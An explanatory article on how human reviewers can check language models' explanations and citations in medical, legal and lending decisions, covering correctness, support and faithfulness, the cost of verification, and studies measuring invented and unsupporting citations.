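# Verifiable explanations from language models in high-stakes decisions

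## What is a human reviewer asked to check?

A verifiable explanation is a set of reasons given with a computer system's answer that lets a person find out, with acceptable time and effort, whether the answer is correct. The idea comes from research on decision support, which is software that offers information or recommendations to people making decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug or grant a loan. Much of this software now runs on language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. Language models easily write reasons for bad recommendations as well as good ones, so somebody has to check the reasons before acting on them. What the check can establish depends on what the person is checking for, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between several different questions.

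### The person who decides

Decision support is much older than language models. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists automatic alerts, clinical guidelines, documentation templates and diagnostic aids as forms of medical decision support. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "AI-advised decision making" for cases where an AI system makes a recommendation about a single case and may explain it. A human reviewer then makes the final decision to accept, change or reject the recommendation, based on the case itself, the recommendation and any explanation. The explanation consists of the reasons the model shows the reviewer alongside its answer.

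One reason to keep a human reviewer is the hope of complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Another comes from a US statute that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that the software is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

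The number of people in the reviewer's position has grown quickly, at least in medicine. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, describes a study of how 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, most often about treatment, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. A heart specialist who asks about a skin disease has less knowledge of her own to check the answer against. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which relies on self-reports from 1,692 physicians, over 80% said they use AI at work, and nearly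 40% said they use it to summarise research and standards of care.

### Reasons before the answer, after it, and out of sight

A language model writes its output one small piece of text (a token) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, though it may not in a given case. If the model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it.

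A reviewer may still need a defence of the answer. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from legal theory between how someone arrives at an answer and how they defend it, and note that mathematicians publish polished proofs which may look nothing like the route to the discovery. They instructed four mid-sized open models to state a conclusion first and then justify it under set headings, on 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. The models averaged 83.9% accuracy in this format, against 78.6% when told to think step by step and 80.9% when they gave a bare answer. No human readers took part, so the experiment did not test whether people could check the conclusion-first answers more easily. Qian and colleagues also warn that a well-structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

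Many current models also do reasoning that the reviewer cannot see. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, the model works through a problem in its own words before it responds, but no setting returns that raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, though on the newest Claude models they have to request it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the model may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, which developers cannot see either, though they can request a summary.

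Hidden reasoning makes it harder to distinguish an explanation written before a decision from one written after it. A model may show a reviewer a numbered argument that ends in a recommendation, but it may have reached that recommendation much earlier, in text nobody outside the company can read.

The term "explanation" therefore excludes hidden reasoning. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether model-written justifications help people spot errors, also counts only what the user sees and excludes any internal chain of thought. If a hospital's or a lender's software shows the reviewer a summary of the reasoning, the summary is part of the explanation, but the reasoning it summarizes is not.

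The same problem of order arises with sources. Some systems retrieve documents first and have the model write an answer that cites them. Others let the model answer and then search for documents that support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model already has an answer from its training and then looks for a document to cite for it. The term applies equally well when a model attaches a plausible reason to an answer it reached some other way.

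### Correctness, support and faithfulness

A reviewer who looks at an answer and its explanation might want to know any of the following:

- Is the answer right? This is correctness.
- Does each cited source back the claim attached to it? This is support.
- Does the explanation reflect what actually led the model to its answer? This is faithfulness.

Researchers use these words inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues note that some call support "answer faithfulness", and that others, writing about explanations in general, treat "correctness" and "faithfulness" as the same property. Readers of a "faithfulness" score therefore have to look up what the researchers measured.

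A slightly extended example from Wallat and colleagues shows that an explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The documents the model retrieves include one stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. Suppose they also include a 1985 atlas that gives Bonn as the capital of the Federal Republic, which was true of West Germany at the time, and a newspaper article about government ministries with offices in Bonn.

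| Answer | Passage cited | What led the model to the answer | Correct? | Supported? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | That passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Memory from training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Berlin | The remark about nightlife | Memory from training | Yes | No | No |
| Bonn | The 1985 atlas | Memory from training | No | Yes | No |
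| Bonn | The article about ministries | That article, misread | No | No | Yes |

Each property appears once in the table without the other two. The atlas is perhaps the hardest case for a conscientious reviewer, who opens the source and finds exactly the statement the model attributed to it, but would still be wrong to accept the answer. The two answers that cite the plain statement about Berlin are also hard to review because they are identical on the screen. They differ in what happened inside the model, which a reviewer cannot discover by reading.

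Wallat and colleagues would call the citation of the misread article unfaithful. Under their formal definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Keeping support separate from faithfulness has a practical advantage, though, because an accurate report of a misreading shows a reviewer which passage the model misread.

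Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, tried to measure the three properties separately. They gave a small model 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one document. The model's answers matched the reference answers 53.5% of the time, while its citations scored 71.6% against the documents the test lists as evidence. So the model often cited the right documents but gave an answer that was marked wrong. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which compared strings of text and could reject a right answer worded differently. Citing a document with the right title also doesn't establish support, which requires the document to back the particular claim.

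To estimate what influenced an answer, Faizan and Alharthi removed one document at a time and ran the model again. This takes about eleven runs per question, so they left it out of the full test and reported only one worked example. The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and its citations passed the check, but removing one of the cited documents changed the output little, and seven uncited documents counted as influential. The count of seven deserves little weight because the cut-off for "influential" was set relative to the other documents for the same question, so about half of them would usually pass it. The example does show how to look for faithfulness by changing the input and running the model again.

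For the decision at hand, such as whether a patient should have a drug, the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is correct. Support is evidence of correctness, and good evidence when the source is reliable and current. Whether the reviewer also needs faithfulness is more contested. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to individual decisions. In their view, an explanation is useful for such decisions to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the answer. Wallat and colleagues hold that trust in a cited answer is justified only if the citations are faithful, especially in law and medicine, where documents are complex and a simple check against the source may be difficult.

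The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and allow that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave elsewhere. A reviewer who can independently establish that an answer is right has little need to know how the model reached it, but one who cannot may have to judge instead whether the model went about the task properly. In some decisions the process also matters for its own sake, as when a lender must not let an applicant's ethnicity affect the outcome.

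### Three kinds of explanation

Three of the many kinds of explanation contain definite claims that a reviewer can try to test. Suppose a model recommends half the usual dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys.

A citation-based explanation cites passages in documents or records to support its claims. Here, these might be a paragraph of the prescribing guideline and a line in the patient's blood results. A rule-based explanation derives the answer by applying stated rules to stated facts. For example, if the rule is to halve the dose when kidney function falls below a certain level, and this patient's is below that level, the dose is halved. Lawyers are trained to write in roughly this way, giving the conclusion, then the rule, then its application. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the model's answer, for instance that the model would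 have recommended the full dose if the kidney result had been normal. One explanation can combine all three types, and in practice a rule usually needs a citation to show where it comes from.

The effort a reviewer puts in varies as much as the explanation does. Inspection, the form of checking that takes the least effort, means judging an explanation only by reading it, without opening the sources, rerunning the model or using any other tool. A reviewer who inspects the dosing explanation may notice that a step does not follow, but will not notice that the guideline gives a different threshold unless she remembers it.

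### Accepting a wrong answer

Overreliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Its definition also covers handing a decision to an AI system that should not be making it. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suspect that language models make overreliance worse, because fluent and persuasive prose adds to people's existing tendencies to defer to machines and to treat them as human.

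Overreliance is easy to miss in overall results. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a person who accepts every answer unread will also be right on 90% and will catch none of the errors. To find out whether reviewers are checking anything, you have to look separately at the cases where the model was wrong.

### An invented loan application

In this invented example, a lender's policy is to refuse a loan when the applicant's monthly debt payments exceed 40% of gross income (income before tax and other deductions). The applicant's file shows monthly gross pay of £3,400, take-home pay of £3,000 and debt payments of £1,350. A language model with access to the policy and the file recommends refusal because the applicant's debts are "45% of income". The reviewer, a loan officer, has the policy, the file and that one-line explanation, and must accept, change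 or reject the recommendation.

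## What makes an explanation checkable?

The loan officer can test the model's reason for refusal with one division. Debt payments of £1,350 are 45% of the applicant's take-home pay but only 39.7% of gross pay, and the policy counts gross pay, so that reason fails. The check takes about a minute because the policy defines the right answer and the file holds both figures. If the model had written that it recommended refusal "mainly because of existing debts and length of employment", the officer would have known which factors the model claimed to have weighed, but would have had nothing to test.

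In Fok and Weld's general theory, explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Research on explainable AI has mostly had other aims, such as building models whose workings people can follow or describing a model's workings after the fact.

### Paths and certificates

Their main example is a maze. Someone asks a model whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and the model answers yes. If the model gives only that answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze themselves, which would make the model pointless. If the model also draws its route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a route may mean trying many dead ends, while checking one takes time proportional to its length.

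Computer scientists call evidence of this sort a certificate. Fok and Weld compare the maze with NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, although a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network with 30 points and 60 links has about 206 trillion possible colourings, but checking one means looking at each link only once. The comparison is loose, since computers solve mazes easily, but a person still finds it harder to solve a maze than to check a solution.

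Most explanations that researchers have tested are unlike certificates. The most common kind, feature importance, lists the parts of the input that most influenced the model. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list age and earlier arrests. That list doesn't show whether the defendant will reoffend, and a wrong prediction can come with an equally sensible list. Occasionally the explanation reveals an error, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare because models often err for plausible reasons. Even then, the diagnosis might be right, so the doctor still has to read the whole scan and saves no time.

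The maze example has a similar limitation. A legal route proves that the answer is "yes", but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the answer is "no", because another route may exist. A model could support a "no" by tracing an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit, but many negative answers have no proof that is so easy to check. For example, a lawyer can confirm fairly quickly that a cited case supports her client, but she has to search the case law to confirm that no case goes against him.

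Any claim that an option is the best includes a negative claim, that nothing better exists. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the model must say which exit has the shortest route. They conjecture that drawing the route to the chosen exit would do little to help a person check the answer, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three would be enough. The second conjecture seems too optimistic, because a person could measure the three lines but could not tell from them whether the model had missed a shorter route to one of the exits. Similarly, a well-argued case for one drug does not help a doctor judge the drugs that the model left out.

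### What earlier studies found

The evidence for the theory is a table of 29 results from 25 earlier papers. For each result, Fok and Weld recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the study found complementary performance. The results fall into three groups:

| Did the explanation enable verification? | Did the person and the model together beat either alone? | Results | Examples of tasks |
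|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting income, reoffending or share prices; spotting fake reviews; treating sepsis |
| No | Yes, but also with only the recommendation and a confidence score | 3 | Judging the tone of a review; logic questions; classifying images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes; trivia; factual questions answered from Wikipedia |

No verifiable explanation in the table failed to help. But the table is Fok and Weld's interpretation of existing studies, one of which they had co-written. They decided which explanations enabled verification when the results were already public, so hindsight may have influenced them. The type of task also varied with the type of explanation. Of the 21 failures, 17 used feature importance, often to support predictions that would have been hard to check with any explanation, whereas the five successes all involved questions with definite answers.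 In two of those five, people could question the model interactively, which may itself have helped. Most of the systems were also much simpler than current language models.

The 21 failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because failure is the normal outcome, so the five successes provide most of the evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of many experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision-making tasks.

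A newer experiment with language models fits the theory in part. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. The model answered 60% of these questions correctly. People who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities for each option. On visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern, written explanations gave no measurable gain over the answer alone. One plausible reason is that a reader can check a logical argument line by line against the question, while matching a verbal description to a visual pattern may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

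The LSAT result also shows how uncertain the classification is. Fok and Weld had put logic questions among the cases where explanations did not enable verification, based on an older experiment. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from that experiment, and people who saw them scored only 55.5%. So explanations of the same kind of question can differ a good deal in how much they help. The study had only 20 people in each group, and it could not establish complementary performance because nobody answered the LSAT questions without the model. Even the best group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

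### Degrees of verifiability

Fok and Weld place explanations on a spectrum by how easily they let someone check an answer. A complete route through a maze is close to the easy end. A route missing its last tenth is also near that end, because it still saves most of the searching. At the other end are questions whose answers nobody can check at the time.

Predicting reoffending is one of these. Whether someone commits another crime depends partly on events that have not happened yet, which no explanation can supply. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. A model that gives the same advice on both will be wrong about one of them, and the reviewer could not have known which from the files. Similarly, the loan officer's division settled whether the application breached the 40% rule, but it could not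 show whether the applicant will repay. Many high-stakes decisions contain a checkable question about rules or records within a larger question about the future.

Whether an explanation can be checked also depends on what the reviewer knows. Even to check a route through the maze, a person has to know that it may not cross a wall. To check an explanation of a prostate scan, a doctor has to know where the gland lies and that dark areas may indicate a tumour. Psychologists who study groups have a related concept, demonstrability. On problems such as mathematical puzzles, a group needs only one member with the right answer, provided that member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to recognise it as correct. A heart specialist who asks a model about a skin disease may not know enough to recognise a correct answer, however good the explanation is.

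Explanations of the same form can also fall at different points on the spectrum. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, a model asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. That sentence is enough to verify the answer. In the second, a model asked whether a film review is favourable answers "yes" and highlights real praise for the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, but a person checking the answer would have to read the rest of the review to find that out.

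The form of the supporting material affects how long a check takes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages a search tool picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and the quality of their checks was comparable. They were also quick with the model's explanations, but relied on them too much and lost accuracy.

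### The cost of a check

In principle, even a very poor model can help a person who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the model is right, they can accept those answers and sort the other images themselves, raising their accuracy to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8), or 82%. But this calculation doesn't include the time spent checking. For every hundred images, the person has to reject 90 wrong answers to get two more images right.

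People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the maze experiments behind one of the five successes in the table. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Showing them the AI's route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the problem alone and the ease of accepting the answer without doing either. In further experiments, overreliance fell when the route was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. However, every wrong answer came with a route that visibly crossed a wall, which made the errors easier to spot than a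 language model's mistakes usually are.

A simple inequality shows when checking is worthwhile:

V + cU + mL < U + hL

U is the time a reviewer needs to decide a case unaided, and V is the time to read and check the explanation. c is the share of cases in which the reviewer, after checking, rejects the model's answer and decides the case afresh. The share of final decisions that are wrong is m with checking and h without the model. L is the harm from a wrong decision, converted into time.

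Suppose that a reviewer takes 30 minutes to decide a case alone and gets 3 in 100 wrong, that the model gets 10 in 100 wrong, and that each wrong decision costs 600 minutes to put right. Inspection takes 5 minutes and catches 2 of the 10 errors. A proper check, with the sources open, takes 8 minutes and catches 8. To keep the sums short, assume that reviewers never reject a right answer and that they get every case they redo right. For 100 cases, the totals in minutes are:

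| What the reviewer does | Time spent | Wrong decisions | Cost of wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 3,000 | 3 | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Accepts every answer unread | 0 | 10 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Inspects the explanation | 560 | 8 | 4,800 | 5,360 |
| Checks the explanation | 1,040 | 2 | 1,200 | 2,240 |

In these invented figures, inspection saves more time than any other method that involves reading, but the overall result is still worse than if the reviewer had ignored the model. Inspection beats working alone only if the harm from a wrong decision is equivalent to less than about 490 minutes of lost time. As that harm grows, the time saved matters less, so in a high-stakes decision the choice depends on whether checking lets through fewer errors than the reviewer would make unaided.

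The person who checks may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose each wrong decision takes 60 minutes of the reviewer's time and the employer bears the rest of the loss. The reviewer then loses 600 minutes by accepting everything unread and 1,160 by checking properly, so does best to accept everything. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a fuller mathematical model, where workers also choose how hard to check. Extra effort catches more errors, but each further bit of effort catches fewer than the last and is more of a burden. The paper proves that a tiny difference in skill at catching errors can tip a rational worker from careful checking to accepting everything, or to not using the AI at all. In its formula, the benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so workers have less reason to look for the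 remaining errors when the model is more accurate.

### The verification-value paradox

The most direct arguments about whether checking is worth the effort come from law. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, found that lawyers must either verify every proposition and citation by hand, losing much of the promised efficiency, or use the tools without knowing how far to trust them. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues more generally that lawyers have to check everything a language model gives them. Models have no built-in link to the facts, users cannot see how they reach their answers, and lawyers owe duties of honesty to the court and must stand by whatever they file. The net value of a model is therefore the time it saves minus the time that checking takes. More important documents need more thorough checks, so on Yuvaraj's account the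 net value is often negligible.

In terms of the inequality, Yuvaraj's hypothesis is that V is usually close to U in legal work. The argument rests on lawyers' duties and the technology's faults, and includes no timings of lawyers at work. An example in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a commentary by the lawyer Stephen Embry, shows how much those timings matter. A model does ten hours' worth of research and returns 25 citations. Embry estimates that confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more, which is about 19 minutes per citation. If each citation led straight to the relevant passage and took five minutes to check, checking all 25 would take just over two hours.

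*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and expert witnesses, so AI did not create the burden of checking. It also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, and points out that Yuvaraj has no data from timing studies. The comparison with existing habits has some force, but a junior colleague rarely invents a case. A lawyer who commented on the critique noted that it may take a long time to be sure that a case does not exist.

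Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that a language model searching the web for hard-to-find facts used about 75 searches and other tool calls to find a candidate answer, but only 18 to verify one. This gap may not carry over to people checking legal arguments, because the checker in the study was a machine and a legal argument has fewer points that can be settled by looking them up.

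Checking a long piece of reasoning can take more effort than producing it if the reviewer struggles to follow it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research done largely by AI, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line program takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic first. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), the researchers spent longer reviewing a mathematical argument and its certificate than they had spent producing the solution with language models, mainly because the models' write-ups were ambiguous and had gaps.

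Yuvaraj's claim is therefore too broad for legal work as a whole, but it is strong for checking the cases that a model cites. A lawyer can do that with modest effort, especially with a link to the right page. But she also needs to know whether the model missed a case that would defeat her argument, and she can't learn that from the cases it found. To rule it out, she has to do much of the research that the model was supposed to save her.

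## Do cited sources support what the model says, and do people open them?

The time a lawyer needs to check 25 citations depends largely on how many are bad. She can confirm a good one in a few minutes. When she finds a bad one, she has to work out whether the claim is false or only badly sourced, then find another source or drop the point. How often she finds bad citations depends partly on how the software attaches sources to its answers.

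### How a citation gets into an answer

Most systems retrieve documents first and have the model cite them as it writes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe a fairly typical example, a tool called CORA that answers questions about skin disease in four steps:

1. A search program finds the 50 passages that most resemble the question in a store of guidelines, textbooks and case reports.
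2. A language model judges whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the search to fill the gap, for up to three rounds in all.
3. Another program ranks everything found, keeps the ten best passages and gives each a number.
4. A second language model answers from those passages and lists the numbers of the ones it used.

The model writes those numbers as it writes any other text, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that a listed passage supports the answer.

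The model may also have seen very little of a source it cites. Research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, mostly work from the extracts that a search engine returns with each result. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two OpenAI models opened between 9% and 30% of the pages they cited, depending on the set of questions, while two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, opened between 0.2% and 3.5%. Showing a model more of each source can help. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model either 400 or 1,500 characters of each paper it retrieved. With the longer extracts, the share of cited claims that the papers supported rose from 45% to 58%.

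A system that looks for sources only after the model has answered can easily pick the wrong ones, because the same figure or phrase may appear in passages unrelated to the claim. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried a crude version of this on summaries of basketball games. Their program linked each number in the finished text to any entry in the game statistics with the same value, and only 35% to 46% of its links pointed to the right entry. A program that also considered the surrounding words would do better. Chaganti tested several ways to repair a finished report, such as dropping weakly supported claims or finding new sources for them. The repairs raised the share of supported claims, but the reports then cited fewer of the relevant papers.

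A stricter method requires exact quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about heart disease and diabetes and attach to each claim a short passage copied word for word from a clinical guideline. Ordinary software can search the guideline for each passage and reject any it does not find. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the quoted words support the claim.

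### Figures copied from a record

When the source is a table or database, the model does not have to write the figures itself. In SymGen, a method that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues propose, the model writes the name of a field in the record, and ordinary software replaces the name with the stored value. The model therefore cannot mistype or invent the value. For the loan application described earlier, a model might write "monthly debts of [debt_payments] against gross pay of [gross_pay]", and the loan officer would see "£1,350" and "£3,400" in place of the field names.

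The officer could also move the cursor over a figure to see which field it came from. SymGen allows calculations on fields, so the mistaken "45% of income" would have the label "debt_payments ÷ take_home_pay". An officer who knew the policy uses gross pay could spot the mistake without doing the division.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested whether these links help people check a text. They recruited 60 people online to compare summaries of basketball games with the match statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers had put an error in about half of the summaries by swapping one field for another whose value differed by no more than two. People found the errors equally often with and without the links, but took about 20% less time with them (1.98 minutes per summary against 2.50). They also felt slightly more confident with the links (4.63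 out of 5 against 4.44).

The links made checking faster but did not help people find more errors, even though each link showed the field that a wrong figure had come from. One participant's comment suggests that this was because people without the links could still compare the text with the table, only more slowly. In this experiment, then, the links saved the reviewer's time without reducing the harm from wrong decisions. They could matter more in a long medical record or a set of company accounts, where a reviewer might give up the search, but the experiment did not test this.

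With SymGen, the words around a figure can still be wrong even if the figure is right. For example, a model might write that debts of £1,350 are "well within" a limit that they exceed. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from MIT EECS, the university department where the work took place, adds that the model may choose the wrong field without the checker noticing. The method also needs structured data such as tables, but much of the evidence in law and medicine is ordinary prose.

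### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall, as Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, define it, is the share of claims that their cited sources support. Suppose that an answer makes five claims and gives six citations:

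| Claim | Sources cited | Sources that support it | Is the claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 of 5 |

Precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%, and recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%. When precision is low, a reviewer opens useless sources, and when recall is low, they have to check claims without help from the citations.

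Either score can be high while the other is low. If the model in the example kept only its citation for claim 2, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. A model could also raise recall by attaching many sources to every claim, since one of them may support it, but the reviewer would then have more sources to check.

An answer with perfect scores on both can still be wrong, because a source may be out of date, like the 1985 atlas. The presence of citations is an even weaker sign of correctness. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear relation between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. With only six chatbots, though, a modest relation could easily have gone undetected.

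### Four failures, from easy to hard to see

Some citation failures take much more work to notice than others. The table uses the earlier example of a model that recommends half the usual drug dose for a patient with weak kidneys.

| What is wrong | Example | How a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The model cites an invented journal article | Try to open it |
| The source is off topic | The article is about a different drug | Read the title or summary |
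| The source is on topic but does not support the claim | The guideline covers this drug and weak kidneys, but sets a different threshold for halving the dose | Read the relevant passage closely |
| The source supports the claim, but the model left out contrary evidence | A newer guideline has withdrawn the advice | Search for sources that the model did not cite |

Inspection does not reliably reveal any of these. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists a similar sequence in law, with invented cases, real cases that do not support the point, and real cases that a court has since overturned. A free lookup tool catches the invented cases. Finding the misstated ones requires careful reading, and finding the overturned ones requires a citator, a database that tracks what later courts did with each decision.

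### Sources that do not exist

Models that cite from memory often give references that nobody can trace. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, a test of a chat tool built on GPT-4, the researchers could confirm the existence of only 60 of 162 references. Newer models may avoid inventing references but still give none that a doctor can use. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a test of four models on rare diseases without any search tool. None gave a relevant identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead wrote references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", and a PubMed search for that one returned over 600 papers.

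Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave when answering research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, depending on the system. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

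The two research agents in the study fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. Most of the difference came from Google's agent, which fabricated 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%. Link failures also varied by subject in a separate test on questions written by experts, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine did not open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

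Software can catch most dead links before a reviewer sees them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links confirmed as dead fell below 1% for all three. A much smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool could not determine the status of another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or charged for access.

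Many court filings have cited invented sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a document that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of similar decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), it held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of which courts had issued that year. It held 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and more than 2,000 by mid-November, when Hicks reported the number. Most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves.

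The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people prepared with AI or how much invented material went unnoticed. The growth could reflect wider use of AI, better detection or both.

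### Real sources that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) show in *Cited but Not Verified* that a cited link can work and lead to a page on the right subject without supporting the claim, which a hurried reviewer may miss. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. The questions came from a pool of 130, although the success rates in the paper fit about 30 questions per model better. Software tested whether each cited link worked, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

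| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
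| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. The three open models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, often failed to produce a report with citations.

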